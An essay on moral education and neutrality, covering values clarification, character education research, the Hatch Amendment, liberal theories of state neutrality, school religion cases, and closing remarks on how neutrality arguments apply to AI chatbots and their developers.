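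Clark Power and Reimer studied one such school, the Cluster School in Massachusetts, for four years and identified four problems there: race relations, stealing, absenteeism and drugs. Pupils and teachers proposed rules, agreed on them and enforced them together. According to Leming, pupils eventually behaved better in three of the four areas. The school never formed a shared norm against drugs, because pupils didn't agree with their teachers that the school needed one.

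This is more direct evidence about behavior than the dilemma studies provided, though it comes from a small and unusual school, and Power worked closely with Kohlberg. Leming attributes the improvement to strong peer pressure within a democratic setting. Critics had objected to peer pressure in values clarification, where it was an unwelcome side effect of voting by show of hands, but at the Cluster School it helped make the rules work.

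The failure over drugs suggests that the pupils' votes were real. Pupils had an interest in stopping theft, since any of them might be the next victim, but many apparently saw no such reason to give up drugs. Their teachers could keep arguing, as Kohlberg now allowed, but if the teachers imposed a ban, they would again be telling pupils what to do.

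## The case for teaching character and the decline of values clarification

Many Americans thought teachers should tell pupils what to do. Christianity Today's *Reading, Writing, and Right from Wrong* cites a Gallup poll from the late 1970s in which 79 percent of respondents, and 84 percent of parents with children in public schools, wanted schools to teach morals and moral behavior. Around the same time, New York's education department estimated that four-fifths of the state's schools offered some program to help pupils clarify their values and measure their conduct, though this was not necessarily what parents had in mind.

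Two philosophers, William Bennett and Edwin Delattre, opened *Moral education in the schools*, a 1978 essay in the archive of National Affairs, by tracing the belief in moral teaching at school back to Thomas Jefferson and Benjamin Franklin. Edward Wynne, an education professor in Chicago, argued in *The Great Tradition in Education* (1985) that most cultures had put it ahead of academic learning. Thomas Lickona and William Kilpatrick made similar arguments in popular books in the early 1990s. All of them wanted some form of character education, and their combined argument goes roughly like this:

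1. Adults influence children's character whether or not they mean to.
2. Americans agree on enough virtues, such as honesty and kindness, for a public school to teach them.
3. Children need good habits before they can usefully reflect on morality.
4. If teachers say nothing, children will take their values from classmates and advertisers.
5. So schools should teach the agreed virtues deliberately, through instruction, example and practice.

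### Influence and agreement

The Education Next essayist writes that every school "envelops its students in a moral climate," even if nobody has thought about what that climate should be. Wynne used this point to dismiss worries about indoctrination. Pupils have to attend school, and a public school that excludes religious practice is already teaching them something about religion. He concluded that school "should and must be inherently indoctrinative."

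This conclusion depends on calling any influence indoctrination if children haven't agreed to it. But influence need not bypass a pupil's judgment, and a teacher who can't avoid influencing her class still has to decide how forcefully to do so. In their handbook chapter *Character Education*, Lapsley and Narvaez think that because moral influence is inevitable, schools have reason enough to plan their moral teaching and be open about it. That seems right, but Kohlberg's followers could accept it as easily as Wynne's.

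The claim about agreement also has some support. Dabdoub repeats the recollections of a retired teacher quoted by Lickona. When younger colleagues said their values differed from hers, she would ask whether they couldn't at least teach honesty, kindness and responsibility. Lapsley and a colleague later studied which traits people associate with good character, and honest, trustworthy, loyal, respectful and caring were all in the top ten.

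People agree less about what the virtues require. Lickona thought it clearly wrong for unmarried teenagers to have sex and wanted schools to teach this. Lapsley and Narvaez allow that he may be right, but point out that people with other starting beliefs could disagree. Wynne's list of virtues included obedience and patriotism, and he acknowledged that a Japanese citizen who loved his country during the Second World War was likely to be hostile to Americans. An American pupil whose brother had gone to jail over the draft might have wondered whether patriotism required military service.

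A school can rely on broad agreement about some matters but not others. There is enough agreement for it to tell Neil to stop tormenting Paul, because no plausible list of virtues permits cruelty.

### Habit, peers and advertising

Character educators took their view of habit from Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just things, as they become harpists by playing the harp. In the Catholic Education Resource Center's *How Not to Teach Morality*, Kilpatrick uses this idea to criticize the discussion of dilemmas. In the shoplifting story as he retells it, Jill steals the sweater and classes debate whether her friend Sharon should name her. Kilpatrick thinks children should first learn to answer Jill's question of whether to take the sweater, since most are tempted to take money from their mother's purse long before they have to decide whether to report a friend.

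Delattre told a story about Kohlberg trying a version of the Heinz dilemma on prison inmates and being puzzled by how little it accomplished. The inmates all said at once that the husband should steal the drug. When Kohlberg asked why, they laughed, said, "Because we steal things," and asked why the husband hadn't stolen it to begin with. Delattre used the story to argue that stealing is a dilemma only for someone who already thinks it is wrong.

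The story is a good argument against relying on dilemmas alone, but it doesn't show that more practice at honesty in third grade would have kept these men out of prison. It also doesn't show how much reflection a habit needs. Wynne thought it "ridiculous" to believe that children could objectively assess most of the values they must absorb, and left that job largely to adults. Kilpatrick was more moderate and thought dilemmas could be useful in the upper grades.

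Harmin and Simon shared conservatives' worry about the influence of peers and advertising. They wanted to help children sort out the conflicting messages, while character educators wanted children to accept the teacher's. Lickona tells of an eighth-grade teacher who asked a low-achieving class to list the things they loved to do. The four most popular answers were "sex, drugs, drinking, and skipping school," and under values clarification she had no way to argue with them.

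But a teacher who does argue may still fail to persuade her pupils. *In Search of Effective Character Education* describes a program in Franklin County, Ohio, that gave middle-school pupils three days of lessons on sexuality and marriage, followed by student groups that supported abstinence. Attitudes shifted as intended in the first year, but by the fifth year any effects on attitudes and behavior had disappeared, apparently because schools ran the program unevenly and peer norms grew stronger. A program in South Carolina recruited parents, clergy, newspapers and radio stations as well as teachers, and two years later the estimated pregnancy rate among girls aged 14 to 17 had fallen. Perhaps a teacher can compete with a child's friends and television only when other adults support her, though one county's pregnancy rate is weak evidence for this.

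### Whether neutral teaching caused social decline

Character educators usually began with alarming statistics. Wynne printed a graph showing steep rises in the rates of homicide and suicide among white men aged 15 to 24, and of births to unmarried white women aged 15 to 19. Lickona listed vandalism, cheating, cruelty and drug use, and blamed them partly on schools that had stopped teaching right and wrong. He thought schools had lost the confidence to teach it because Darwin made morality seem changeable, Einstein made it seem relative, and logical positivists, who held that only factual claims could be true or false, made it seem private.

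Wynne's dates make it hard to blame values clarification for the rise in disorder. By his own account, the rise began in the early 1950s, and teachers first heard of the method in 1966. The decline of character education does not easily explain the timing either. Wynne wrote that schools kept giving moral instruction through the 1930s, 1940s and 1950s, even though researchers had lost interest in it, so disorder would have begun to rise while that instruction continued.

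To show that neutral teaching did harm, a researcher would need to compare pupils who received it with similar pupils who didn't, and follow both groups for years. The critics had no such comparison, only two trends that partly overlapped in decades when divorce, drugs, cities and the job market were changing too. The trial in which affective drug education was followed by more drug use is some evidence that a related method could backfire, but it can't explain a national rise in homicide. The exercises also seldom changed anything evaluators measured, so it would be strange if they had transformed a generation.

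Complaints about moral decline also predate the value-neutral teaching blamed for it. Lapsley and Narvaez cite the historian Craig Cunningham, who found similar anxieties in the first decades of the twentieth century, when character education was supposed to be working. Reformers deplored young people's morals, formed pressure groups and drew up competing lists of virtues.

### Parents' protests and the Hatch Amendment

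The criticism still worked politically. Parents' groups attacked values clarification in dozens of states, according to Kilpatrick. Their main legal tool was the Hatch Amendment of 1978, named after Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah. As Education Week summarized it in 1985, schools needed parents' consent before they could require a pupil to submit to federally funded "psychiatric or psychological experimentation, testing, or treatment" that would reveal certain private information, including political affiliations and sexual attitudes.

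For six years the government had no regulation to enforce the amendment. In early 1984 the Education Department held hearings on a proposed one, and parents testified that schools had been breaking the law. According to an Education Week report that April, the parents called values clarification and role playing "tantamount to 'psychological testing'" and said these techniques invaded families' privacy and undermined parents' authority by changing children's values. Under the proposal, the department would investigate complaints and could eventually cut off federal money for an offending program.

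The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly reported in *Will Education Dept Hearings Be Published* that the hearings took place in seven cities and produced more than a thousand pages of testimony. Her *Education Dept Hearings on Pupil Rights* described lessons in which children debated whose lives were worth saving or wrote their own epitaphs. One parent said a teacher had told her child to write a graphic description of his pet dog's death.

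The parents who testified were presumably among the angriest, and Schlafly had an incentive to pick the worst stories. But their complaint about privacy was reasonable, and academic critics had made it too. Calling the exercises psychological treatment had some basis, since the founders had borrowed heavily from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, but it was an exaggeration for activities as simple as a show of hands about yogurt.

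The final regulation came out in September 1984. Education Week quoted Malcolm Lawrence, who coordinated a coalition of Maryland parents and was generally pleased with it. The department had agreed, as he wanted, that the rules would cover two federal agencies that paid for developing teaching materials, including what he called "the whole values-clarification approach to education."

After the rules took effect in November, parents began a letter-writing campaign. A coalition of 26 education groups lobbied Congress to clarify the rules, which they believed improperly extended federal power into local schools. Hatch admitted that some definitions were vague and asked everyone to give the rules time.

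By then Bennett was secretary of education. Hertling (1985), in *Hatch Regulations Misinterpreted, Bennett Asserts*, reported that Bennett supported the regulations but thought conservative groups were reading far too much into them. He thought the disputed rules did not apply to teachers' guides and instructional materials, so one of the best-known opponents of values clarification had declined to use the law against its handbooks. The amendment also covered only federally funded programs, so it would not have applied to a teacher who had bought the handbook herself.

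The timing suggests that the regulations did little to cause the method's decline. Dabdoub writes that it was already discredited by the end of the 1970s and beginning of the 1980s, when book sales fell and fewer schools asked for workshops and lectures. Parents' protests probably mattered more than the rules that came out of them, because principals who wanted to avoid controversy had reason to drop the method before any federal investigation. Kirschenbaum later joked that a principal would rather be accused of having asbestos in the classroom ceilings than of teaching values clarification.

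It is less clear how far the method disappeared. Kilpatrick thought schools had kept the exercises and renamed them drug education, sex education or life skills. Alfie Kohn, an education writer on the other side of the argument, wrote in 1997 that values clarification survived mostly in conservative polemics. He noted that conservatives never said how many school districts still used it, though he gave no count himself.

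### The founders change their minds

Merrill Harmin published his second thoughts in "Value Clarity, High Morality: Let's Go for Both," an article in the May 1988 issue of the magazine Educational Leadership, on *Schools, Parents, and Values*. He wished that he and his colleagues had presented a more balanced picture by stressing that pupils need help in adopting society's moral values as well as in clarifying their own.

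In 2000, after about three decades with values clarification, Howard Kirschenbaum announced that he had left it for character education. According to Dabdoub, he said he had been so determined to avoid authoritarian moralizing that he refused to see the harm his own approach was doing. He thought the approach's fatal flaw was that it took traditional values for granted. Its founders had assumed that people already had enough decency, fairness and strength of character to make good decisions once they had examined their feelings and alternatives.

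Kilpatrick had said much the same about dilemma discussions, which he thought assumed that children already cared about honesty and property. It is significant that Kirschenbaum came to agree with his opponents, since he had spent most of his career defending values clarification. But Dabdoub mentions no new study that changed either man's mind. By 2000 audiences had also moved to character education, though nothing suggests that Kirschenbaum was insincere.

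In the same essay, he still defended part of values clarification. He argued that it had always taught good values without announcing them, such as respect, which pupils learned by listening to each other, and integrity, which they learned by trying to match their actions to their words. He now thought schools should teach and model virtues as well as help pupils direct their own lives.

His explanation can be tested. If values clarification failed because it relied on children already being decent, it should have worked better with those who were already kind and honest. An evaluator could have measured these qualities first, then compared the exercises' effects on children who scored high and low. Without such a study, his explanation is plausible, but so is the simpler one that a few hours of exercises rarely change anyone much.

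### The evidence for character education

Researchers had tested character education long before values clarification existed. Between 1924 and 1929, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied 10,865 young people, most of them in grades 5 to 8, in 23 communities across the United States. In schools that taught character, they set up classroom situations in which pupils could cheat or help others, and recorded what the pupils did.

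Honesty in one situation did not predict honesty very well in another. In Wynne's example, a pupil might cheat on an exam but not steal from the class fund. Pupils who belonged to organizations that claimed to teach honesty were no more honest than others. Hartshorne and May concluded that urging children to be honest had no necessary relation to how they behaved, and that the prevailing methods "probably do little good and do some harm."

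Wynne answered that traditional moral education had never relied on any single program. It worked through families, churches, stories, clubs and punishments, all pushing in the same direction for years, so one would expect a limited course of instruction to have a tiny effect. He also noted that later researchers had reanalyzed the data and thought Hartshorne and May too negative. Both points are fair, but if Wynne is right that only years of pressure from all sides can form character, a school that adds a weekly lesson on honesty shouldn't expect much from it. Defenders of values clarification could also use his argument to say that eight hours of it had been too little.

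Lapsley and Narvaez conclude, more carefully, that people do have lasting dispositions, but that these show up in particular kinds of situations. An aggressive child, for instance, may lash out mainly when something threatens his sense of competence. Neil might be gentle with his little brother and cruel to Paul on the same afternoon. So a teacher who wants to change him would do better to look at what happens between him and Paul than to lecture him about kindness.

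Education Week noted in 1993 that even USA Today had proclaimed a boom in character education, and it warned that such demand could be fickle. Few of the new programs had good evidence that they worked. *In Search of Effective Character Education* describes a San Antonio publisher that claimed to have reached as many as 18,000 classrooms with posters and stories about virtues. Supporters said the publisher's program reduced drug use and vandalism, but they had only testimonials. In Los Angeles, evaluators telephoned 25 school administrators, who reported better discipline and morale after adopting another program, but nobody compared their schools with others.

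A project in Weber County, Utah, did have comparison schools. Over two years, the project's teachers reported a large drop in problem behavior, while problems in the other schools increased. But they knew they were delivering a special program, so their reports have the same weakness as the teacher ratings that made values clarification look good.

The Child Development Project in San Ramon, California, got a much more serious evaluation. Researchers began with three elementary schools in 1982, matched them with three similar schools, and followed pupils from kindergarten through sixth grade and later into junior high. Teachers used stories to encourage sympathy, had children work together and help others, and let them help make classroom decisions.

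After five years, the program's pupils were more considerate of other people's needs and preferred kinder ways of resolving conflicts. Researchers who observed the classes found no difference in negative behavior. The program's pupils did better on friendliness, spontaneous helpfulness and harmony with all the years combined, but not in every grade. The difference in harmony disappeared once researchers accounted for teachers' competence and how much cooperative work the classes did. Cooperative work was part of the program, so it may partly explain how the program improved harmony.

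Researchers made 105 comparisons of pupils in junior high, and only 11 favored those from the program. Chance alone would have produced two or three, but the measures overlapped, so a single chance difference could have shown up several times. Lapsley and Narvaez report that eighth-grade teachers rated former program pupils higher on resolving conflicts, assertiveness and popularity, while Leming reports that teachers saw no difference in how helpful and considerate they were. The project may well have done some good, but less than its backers must have hoped for after so many years.

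The largest federal test was less encouraging. *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development*, published by the Social and Character Development Research Consortium in 2010, evaluated seven programs at seven sites. Researchers at each site randomly assigned elementary schools to adopt a program or carry on as usual, then followed pupils from third to fifth grade. On average, the programs did not improve behavior, social and emotional skills, academic achievement or pupils' view of their schools. The comparison schools often had character activities of their own, so the trial tested whether a packaged program beats what schools already do, not whether it beats having none.

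*A comprehensive meta-analysis of character education programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) pooled more than 200 studies and found a more positive result: an average benefit of about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. This kind of average can be too high, because researchers who find no effect are less likely to publish. It also covers many different programs and outcomes, so a principal can't use it to predict whether a particular program will work.

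That variety is a problem for the whole field. Lapsley and Narvaez discuss a review that credited character education with the success of programs in conflict resolution, health and social skills, although few of them mentioned virtue or character. They also describe a Seattle project that trained teachers to manage classrooms, parents to support schoolwork and children to solve problems with other people. Its pupils later reported less violence, heavy drinking and misconduct at school, but its designers were trying to strengthen children's attachment to school. If any program that improves behavior counts as character education, its success can't show that teachers should instruct children in virtue.

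### Kohn's objection and the reply

Kohn objected that even an effective program might teach the wrong thing. He thought many character educators had a dark view of children and therefore aimed only to instill habits, which he described as getting people to "act unthinkingly" in ways someone else has chosen. Rewards and exhortation suited this goal because they produced compliance. Kohn expected the good behavior to stop soon after the rewards did, since nobody had given the children a reason to continue.

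In a lesson on lying, Kohn wanted the teacher to ask why people lie, whereas a character educator would tell the class that lying is wrong and honesty is important. People often lie because telling the truth doesn't feel safe, and the teacher may be part of the reason. Kohn didn't think this made lying acceptable, but he thought the teacher and the class should work out together how to make honesty easier.

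Wynne had asked whether each generation must "try to completely reinvent society." Kohn answered that children don't have to invent fairness from nothing, but they do have to work out for themselves what it means, even though other people have long known.

The best reply to Kohn is that he misunderstands habit. Lapsley and Narvaez distinguish Aristotle's idea of habit from the conditioned responses of behaviorist psychology. A child learning the harp practices under a good teacher and gradually hears for herself when a note is wrong. Aristotle thought virtue worked similarly, so an honest person also needs to notice when a situation calls for honesty and what honesty requires there. This practice develops judgment. Lapsley and Narvaez admit, though, that many educators hear "habit" and think of conditioning, and that much character education in schools amounts to fussing over the meaning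 of virtue words.

This reply answers Kohn's objection to habit in general, but not his objection to some of the people he was criticizing. Wynne praised courtesy and deference because adults can see them, and he wanted analysis to come only after long training. Alan Lockwood, a strong critic of the research on values clarification, replied to Wynne in the same magazine, agreeing that schools should give explicit attention to ethics but calling Wynne's great tradition "a fanciful construction." His criticism is understandable, since Western philosophy includes Socrates, who taught by questioning accepted beliefs.

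Kohn admired the Child Development Project and wondered whether to call it character education or a replacement for it. Its teachers openly favored kindness and fairness, which Raths's teachers were not supposed to do, and let pupils discuss rules and make decisions, which Wynne distrusted. Pupils tended to reason about helping others in terms of reward and punishment where teachers emphasized control, and reasoned more about other people's needs where pupils took part in decisions. This gives Kohn some support, although teachers who share decisions may differ from strict ones in other ways.

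The studies give little support to either non-directive teaching or exhortation. People who abandoned values clarification nonetheless often treated its failure as evidence for character education. Programs that changed how children and adults treated each other every day had more promising but uneven results. A developer that writes "be honest" into a specification also has to find out whether its training makes the model honest, and in which situations.

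Neil's teacher should tell him that tormenting Paul is wrong, because it is true and because Paul deserves to hear an adult say it. She doesn't need a randomized trial before she says so, but the research gives her little reason to think that telling Neil will be enough to make him stop.

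## Which kinds of neutrality liberal philosophers defend

Political philosophers have spent half a century working out how someone, usually a government, can be neutral about some things and not others. They ask whether a state may use its laws and money to favor some ways of living, for instance by subsidizing opera on the grounds that opera lovers lead richer lives. Liberals who say no want the state to be neutral between "conceptions of the good," meaning people's views of what makes a life worth living, such as Leah's, which includes keeping the Sabbath, or Ruth's, which includes softball.

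### Why liberals want the state to be neutral

In his 1978 essay "Liberalism," Ronald Dworkin argued that a government fails in its duty to treat its citizens as equals if it acts on a view of the good life that only some of them hold. For example, a government that taxes bowlers to pay for opera, because it thinks opera lovers live better, ranks the bowlers below them. Charles Larmore also appealed to equal respect in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), but he thought a state should justify its policies to its citizens the way people handle a disagreement that stalls a conversation, by setting aside the disputed point and looking for a solution in what they still agree on.

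John Rawls thought that free people who reason carefully and in good faith will keep disagreeing about religion and the good life, because the evidence is hard to weigh and their experiences differ. Only force could make them agree. Leah's parents could not accept a law justified only by the claim that Jesus is the son of God, and they needn't be stupid or stubborn to reject it. In *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003), Arneson, a critic of neutrality, writes that its defenders see it as the natural extension of religious tolerance to every dispute about how to live.

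Some liberals don't trust officials to know which lives are good. *The Fluidity of Neutrality* (2009) makes the related argument that governments sometimes take positions on questions they would do better to leave alone, such as which religion is true. An official, like a neutral teacher, can accept any of these arguments without being a relativist.

### Procedure, aim and effect

In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), Rawls distinguished several meanings of neutrality. A state is neutral in procedure if it makes decisions without appealing to contested values. It is neutral in aim if it doesn't intend to favor any permissible way of life, and neutral in effect if its policies don't in fact favor any. A way of life is permissible if it respects other people's rights, so a state can be neutral in aim or effect and still forbid people from tormenting others.

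Suppose a school board in a mostly Lutheran town is deciding what to teach about religion. American courts would forbid some of the plans it could consider, but these plans show how a curriculum can meet one standard of neutrality and fail another.

| What the school teaches, and why | Procedure | Aim | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The history of every religion in town, so that pupils understand their neighbors | Neutral | Neutral | Not neutral, because some pupils leave strict faiths after learning about others |
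| Lutheran doctrine, because pupils who share a faith will fight less | Neutral, if everyone wants less fighting | Not neutral, because the board wants more Lutherans | Not neutral, if the lessons work |
| Every religion equally, because God wants people to choose their faith freely | Not neutral, because many people reject this view of God | Neutral | Not neutral, for the same reason as the history course |
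| Lutheran doctrine, because it is true, in lessons so dull that they change nobody's mind | Not neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |

Rawls gave up neutrality of effect. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) summarize his view that it is impossible to achieve and that trying to counteract the influence of institutions is futile. To cancel the effects of the history course, for example, the board would have to predict how many pupils would leave each faith, then support the faiths losing pupils with money or extra lessons. It would then intend to help particular religions, so it would no longer be neutral in aim.

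Rawls mainly defended neutrality of aim. He did not claim that his theory was procedurally neutral in the strictest sense, because it relies on moral ideas, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal. He also did not think a just society could avoid making it harder for some groups to survive, though he regretted such losses. Even the freedom to leave a church has this effect on some churches.

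### Patten's neutrality of treatment

Suppose the Lutheran town's school opens each day with a Lutheran hymn, because the board has noticed that Lutheran taxpayers then vote for bigger school budgets. Everyone wants the money, the board isn't trying to convert anyone, and no pupil changes faith. The hymn passes all three tests, but Leah's parents could reasonably complain that the school favors Lutherans.

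Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) raises a similar problem about established churches. He proposes judging the state's neutrality by what it gives to, or demands from, people with different ways of life, instead of by its intentions or the results. He calls this neutrality of treatment. In one of his examples, a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents want to play softball and very few want to play cricket, so the cricketers may never have enough players for a game. The town has still treated them neutrally, because they can sign up for the field on the same terms as the softball players.

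Patten describes three ways for a state to do this. It can stay out of an activity, as when it separates church and state. It can supply something nearly everyone needs, such as a fire department that protects synagogues and bowling alleys alike. Or it can give different groups comparable things of their own, such as a skateboard park for some and a swimming pool for others. The school could drop the hymn, or it could let every religious group use a classroom after lessons.

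Equal treatment is easy to measure when the state hands out money or hours on a sports field, but harder to measure in lessons. If a school gives an hour each to Lutheranism and a faith with three local followers, it treats the faiths equally but perhaps not their followers. Tahzib (2019) argues in his doctoral thesis that neutrality has several dimensions, concerning the consequences, justifications and intentions of policies. That would explain why no single test seems to cover every case.

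Patten bases neutrality on fairness. If a town taxes everyone to build an expensive lacrosse facility and builds nothing for other pastimes, residents who don't care for lacrosse have less money for their own interests, and so lose part of their fair opportunity to live by their own values. Patten thinks fairness gives a state a serious reason to be neutral, especially about religion, family and sexuality, but he accepts that other considerations can outweigh it.

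### The objections

The liberal argument has several steps, and critics have attacked most of them:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good.
2. A state that favors one view of the good life puts its money and power behind something that some reasonable citizens reject.
3. That treats those citizens unfairly or disrespectfully.
4. The state can't do enough good in this way to justify such treatment.
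5. So the state should be neutral between views of the good life.

Arneson thinks neutrality has no adequate justification. One problem is that reasonable people disagree about justice as well as about the good life. If disagreement about opera means that the state may not subsidize it, disagreement about progressive taxation should mean that the state may not tax progressively. A liberal could reply that only badly confused people reject her view of justice, but by that standard some views of the good life may be confused too, since hardly anyone could defend devoting a whole life to counting blades of grass.

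The best liberal answer is that a state has to take some position on justice, since even a flat tax is a position, while it doesn't need one on questions about the good life, such as whether opera is worthwhile. This gives the state a reason to treat the two kinds of question differently, but it doesn't show that acting on a well-founded view of the good life would be wrong.

Arneson attacks the third step by imagining a state that receives a windfall and can subsidize opera at no cost to taxpayers. It is hard to see who could complain. Patten suggests that fans of musicals might, because musicals could become more expensive or worse if some fans switched to opera. He concedes that this burden is slight, and that even a modest subsidy paid for by taxpayers could be justified if it kept opera from disappearing.

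Joseph Raz challenged the fourth step in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life, has value only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. Autonomy also requires an adequate range of good options, and a state committed to autonomy may have to support some of them. Raz is therefore a perfectionist, someone who thinks the state may encourage better ways of living, but he based this view on autonomy, a value liberals share.

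Patten replies that a large modern society already has thousands of options. He quotes a later essay in which Raz himself surmised that nearly every society has enough acceptable options, but that many societies bar poor people, foreigners and others from those options. A state can remove those barriers without favoring any way of life.

Patten also points out that perfectionist policies can harm the people they fail to persuade. Suppose the state persuades half the bowlers in a town to take up opera. The other half pay for the campaign, and then the bowling alley closes for lack of customers. If bowling really is an inferior way to spend an evening, the state has further harmed people who were already worse off. This is a strong objection to many actual policies, but a weaker one to a cheap policy that does a lot of good.

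Critics also say that neutrality rests on values that aren't neutral. Thomas Nagel argued in 1973 that Rawls's supposedly fair starting point assumed that the best thing for each person is to pursue his own path unimpeded. Crooked Timber's *Liberal Neutrality Conference* records a similar objection to the argument that a life must be freely chosen to be good, namely that this is itself a controversial claim about the good life.

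Patten accepts that neutrality rests on other values and denies that this is a problem. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. It can treat the Danes and Norwegians neutrally even though its reason for doing so isn't neutral. Similarly, a state can decline to take sides between Lutherans and Jews because it values everyone's opportunity to live by their own beliefs.

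This reply also explains why neutrality doesn't extend to basic rights. If Neil demanded that his school respect his way of life, he would be asking it to let him destroy Paul's freedom in order to protect his own. Neutral liberals never promised him that, so they can condemn cruelty or slavery without contradicting themselves. But they can't claim that their position favors nobody's values. Like the founders of values clarification, they have to state their values and defend them.

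### Exposure, autonomy and the Mozert case

Children are a hard case for neutral liberals, because they are still forming the views that the state is supposed to respect. In 1983 Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a new series of reading books for grades 1 to 8. Vicki Frost, a born-again Christian, found a story about mental telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade reader. She spent more than 200 hours reviewing the series and listed seventeen categories of material she found offensive, including evolution, pacifism and magic. Some schools let children use other books until the school board ended this in November. Schools then suspended several children who refused to read the new series, and seven families sued.

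The superintendent said that neither the books nor the teachers promoted "any particular value or religion," but Tennessee law required public schools to teach character and help pupils "develop positive values." The county also taught critical reading, in which pupils compare ideas and evaluate what they read. Frost didn't want her children making critical judgments where the Bible provided the answer.

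The families in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* won at trial and lost on appeal. In the appeals court's opinion, Lively (1987) distinguished exposing a child to an idea from making her affirm it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1943 that schools could not force Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag, but the Hawkins County schools had not required children to say they believed in telepathy.

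Frost had testified that she could not accept other religious views "on an equal basis with ours." Lively answered that the schools weren't asking her to. They could teach civil tolerance, or living peacefully alongside people of other faiths, but they could not make a child say that all religions are equally good ways to reach God. He also doubted that more balanced books would solve the problem. An expert for the families wanted more about Christianity and Judaism, but if the books had added it, a follower of a smaller religion could have objected.

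By Rawls's standards, the reading program was arguably neutral in aim but probably not in effect, because a book of stories could do more harm to a religion that warns children against imagining other ways of life than to one that doesn't.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud et al. v. Taylor et al* (2025) gave religious parents more protection. Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters into elementary schools and then stopped letting parents excuse their children. The county suggested that teachers respond to a child who said "he can't be a boy if he was born a girl" by calling the comment hurtful. Six justices thought this went far beyond exposure. They also said that courts should ask whether the teaching seriously threatened to undermine the religious beliefs that parents wanted to pass on, rather than whether it went beyond exposure. The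 parents were entitled to have their children excused while the case continued.

Frost would have a better chance under this test, which depends partly on how the teaching is likely to affect a child's faith. But the U.S. Supreme Court let families opt out of the county's lessons rather than requiring the county to make them neutral in effect. Opting out is a more practical remedy than trying to write a story that influences nobody.

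Several liberal philosophers have argued that children need some exposure to other ways of life, whatever their parents want. Amy Gutmann argued that future citizens must learn to respect people they disagree with and to evaluate political arguments, and that these skills also help them choose how to live. Eamonn Callan, in *Creating Citizens* (1997), argued that schools teach such skills even if they teach only the citizenship that Rawls's theory requires, because a pupil who understands why reasonable people disagree about religion can hardly avoid applying the lesson to her own religion. Callan also thought that children have a right not to grow up servile, unable to question what their parents taught them.

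Harry Brighouse wanted schools to help children become autonomous without urging them to. A teacher could show Leah how people evaluate a religious tradition but let her decide whether to evaluate her own. This is more respectful than telling her that only chosen values count, as the seven criteria implied. It is still not neutral in effect, since a girl who knows how to question her faith is more likely to do so. Brighouse could reply that she has an interest in being able to leave a way of life that doesn't suit her. That seems to me a good reason for the lessons, though Frost would not accept it.

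### When a teacher should leave a question open

Teachers also need to know which questions to present as open. They can't just check whether anyone disagrees, because some people deny that the Holocaust happened. In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed that a question is controversial when people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable. Michael Hand defended this test, known as the epistemic criterion, in 2008 and again in *Revisited* (2026).

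Hand, in *Moral education in the community of inquiry* (2020), applies it to moral rules. There is decisively good reason not to cheat, so a teacher should try to persuade her pupils by explaining that reason. The arguments about eating meat are inconclusive, so she should explain both sides and let pupils form their own views. Hand says that treating the rule against cheating as an open question would be "tantamount to deception." He does not consider it indoctrination to persuade pupils with good reasons.

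By the political criterion, a teacher should instead treat a moral question as settled if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights, settle it. Otherwise she should leave it open. The underlying idea is that a public school acts for all citizens. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, attributes a similar view to Matthew Clayton and David Stevens, who want public schools to teach only what politically reasonable citizens could accept. The two tests often agree, but for different reasons:

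- **Slavery.** There is no good argument for owning people, and slavery violates equal rights. A teacher should say it was wrong by either test. The epistemic criterion would have required the same in South Carolina in 1850, when a teacher who looked to local agreement would have said the opposite.
- **Abortion.** By the epistemic criterion, it is open if neither side's case is unreasonable, which I think is true, though committed people on both sides deny it. By the political criterion, it is open only if public values leave it so. Rawls once wrote in a footnote that any reasonable balance of political values supports a right to abortion early in pregnancy, so a teacher who agreed with him might treat that part as settled.
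- **Tax rates.** Whether the top rate should be 35 or 45 percent is open by either test. But a teacher should correct a pupil who thinks that moving into a higher bracket means paying the higher rate on all of one's income. A proposal to tax Jews more than Lutherans would not be open either.

The two criteria would give different answers if a philosopher found a decisive argument that eating meat is wrong, but most citizens remained unconvinced. Under the epistemic criterion, teachers who understood the argument should teach its conclusion, while under the political criterion they should wait, unless the conclusion followed from values that citizens already shared. Tillson sides with the epistemic criterion here, because people can't meaningfully choose how to live if they lack important knowledge. Clayton and Stevens could answer that a state with the power to teach everybody's children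 should be slower to use that power.

The epistemic criterion is also hard to apply. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a reply to Hand, warns that teachers will sometimes mistake their own controversial opinions for settled ones. Warnick and Smith argue that the criterion overlooks how many dimensions controversial teaching has. In *When to Teach for Belief* (2017), Tillson points out that on Hand's account, two teachers could act identically and differ only in whether they intend to persuade. He suggests looking at what teachers do, such as which exam answers they mark wrong, and a school could at least check that.

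### What a private company owes its users

After these arguments, neutrality is still defensible about permissible ways of life and open questions, and its defenders should state the values it rests on. The duty to be neutral is also stronger for some people and institutions than for others. Patten thinks governments have a fairness-based reason to be neutral that doesn't apply in the same way to individuals. His lacrosse example depends on taxes, and a company can't tax anyone. If a company openly sold a chatbot that gave only Catholic advice, Leah's parents could buy a different one.

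The Court's reasons in the Maryland case don't easily apply to chatbots either. It relied on attendance being compulsory, many parents being unable to afford an alternative, and young children trusting their teachers. Those reasons would apply to a public school that made its pupils use a chatbot, but most adults who ask a chatbot about abortion are free to close it.

The argument from distrust of concentrated power applies much better to AI developers. A newspaper with a view about the good life competes with many others, while a single model may advise millions of people. The danger depends on how many people use a model and how easily they can find a different one, so a large company has a stronger reason for restraint than a small one.

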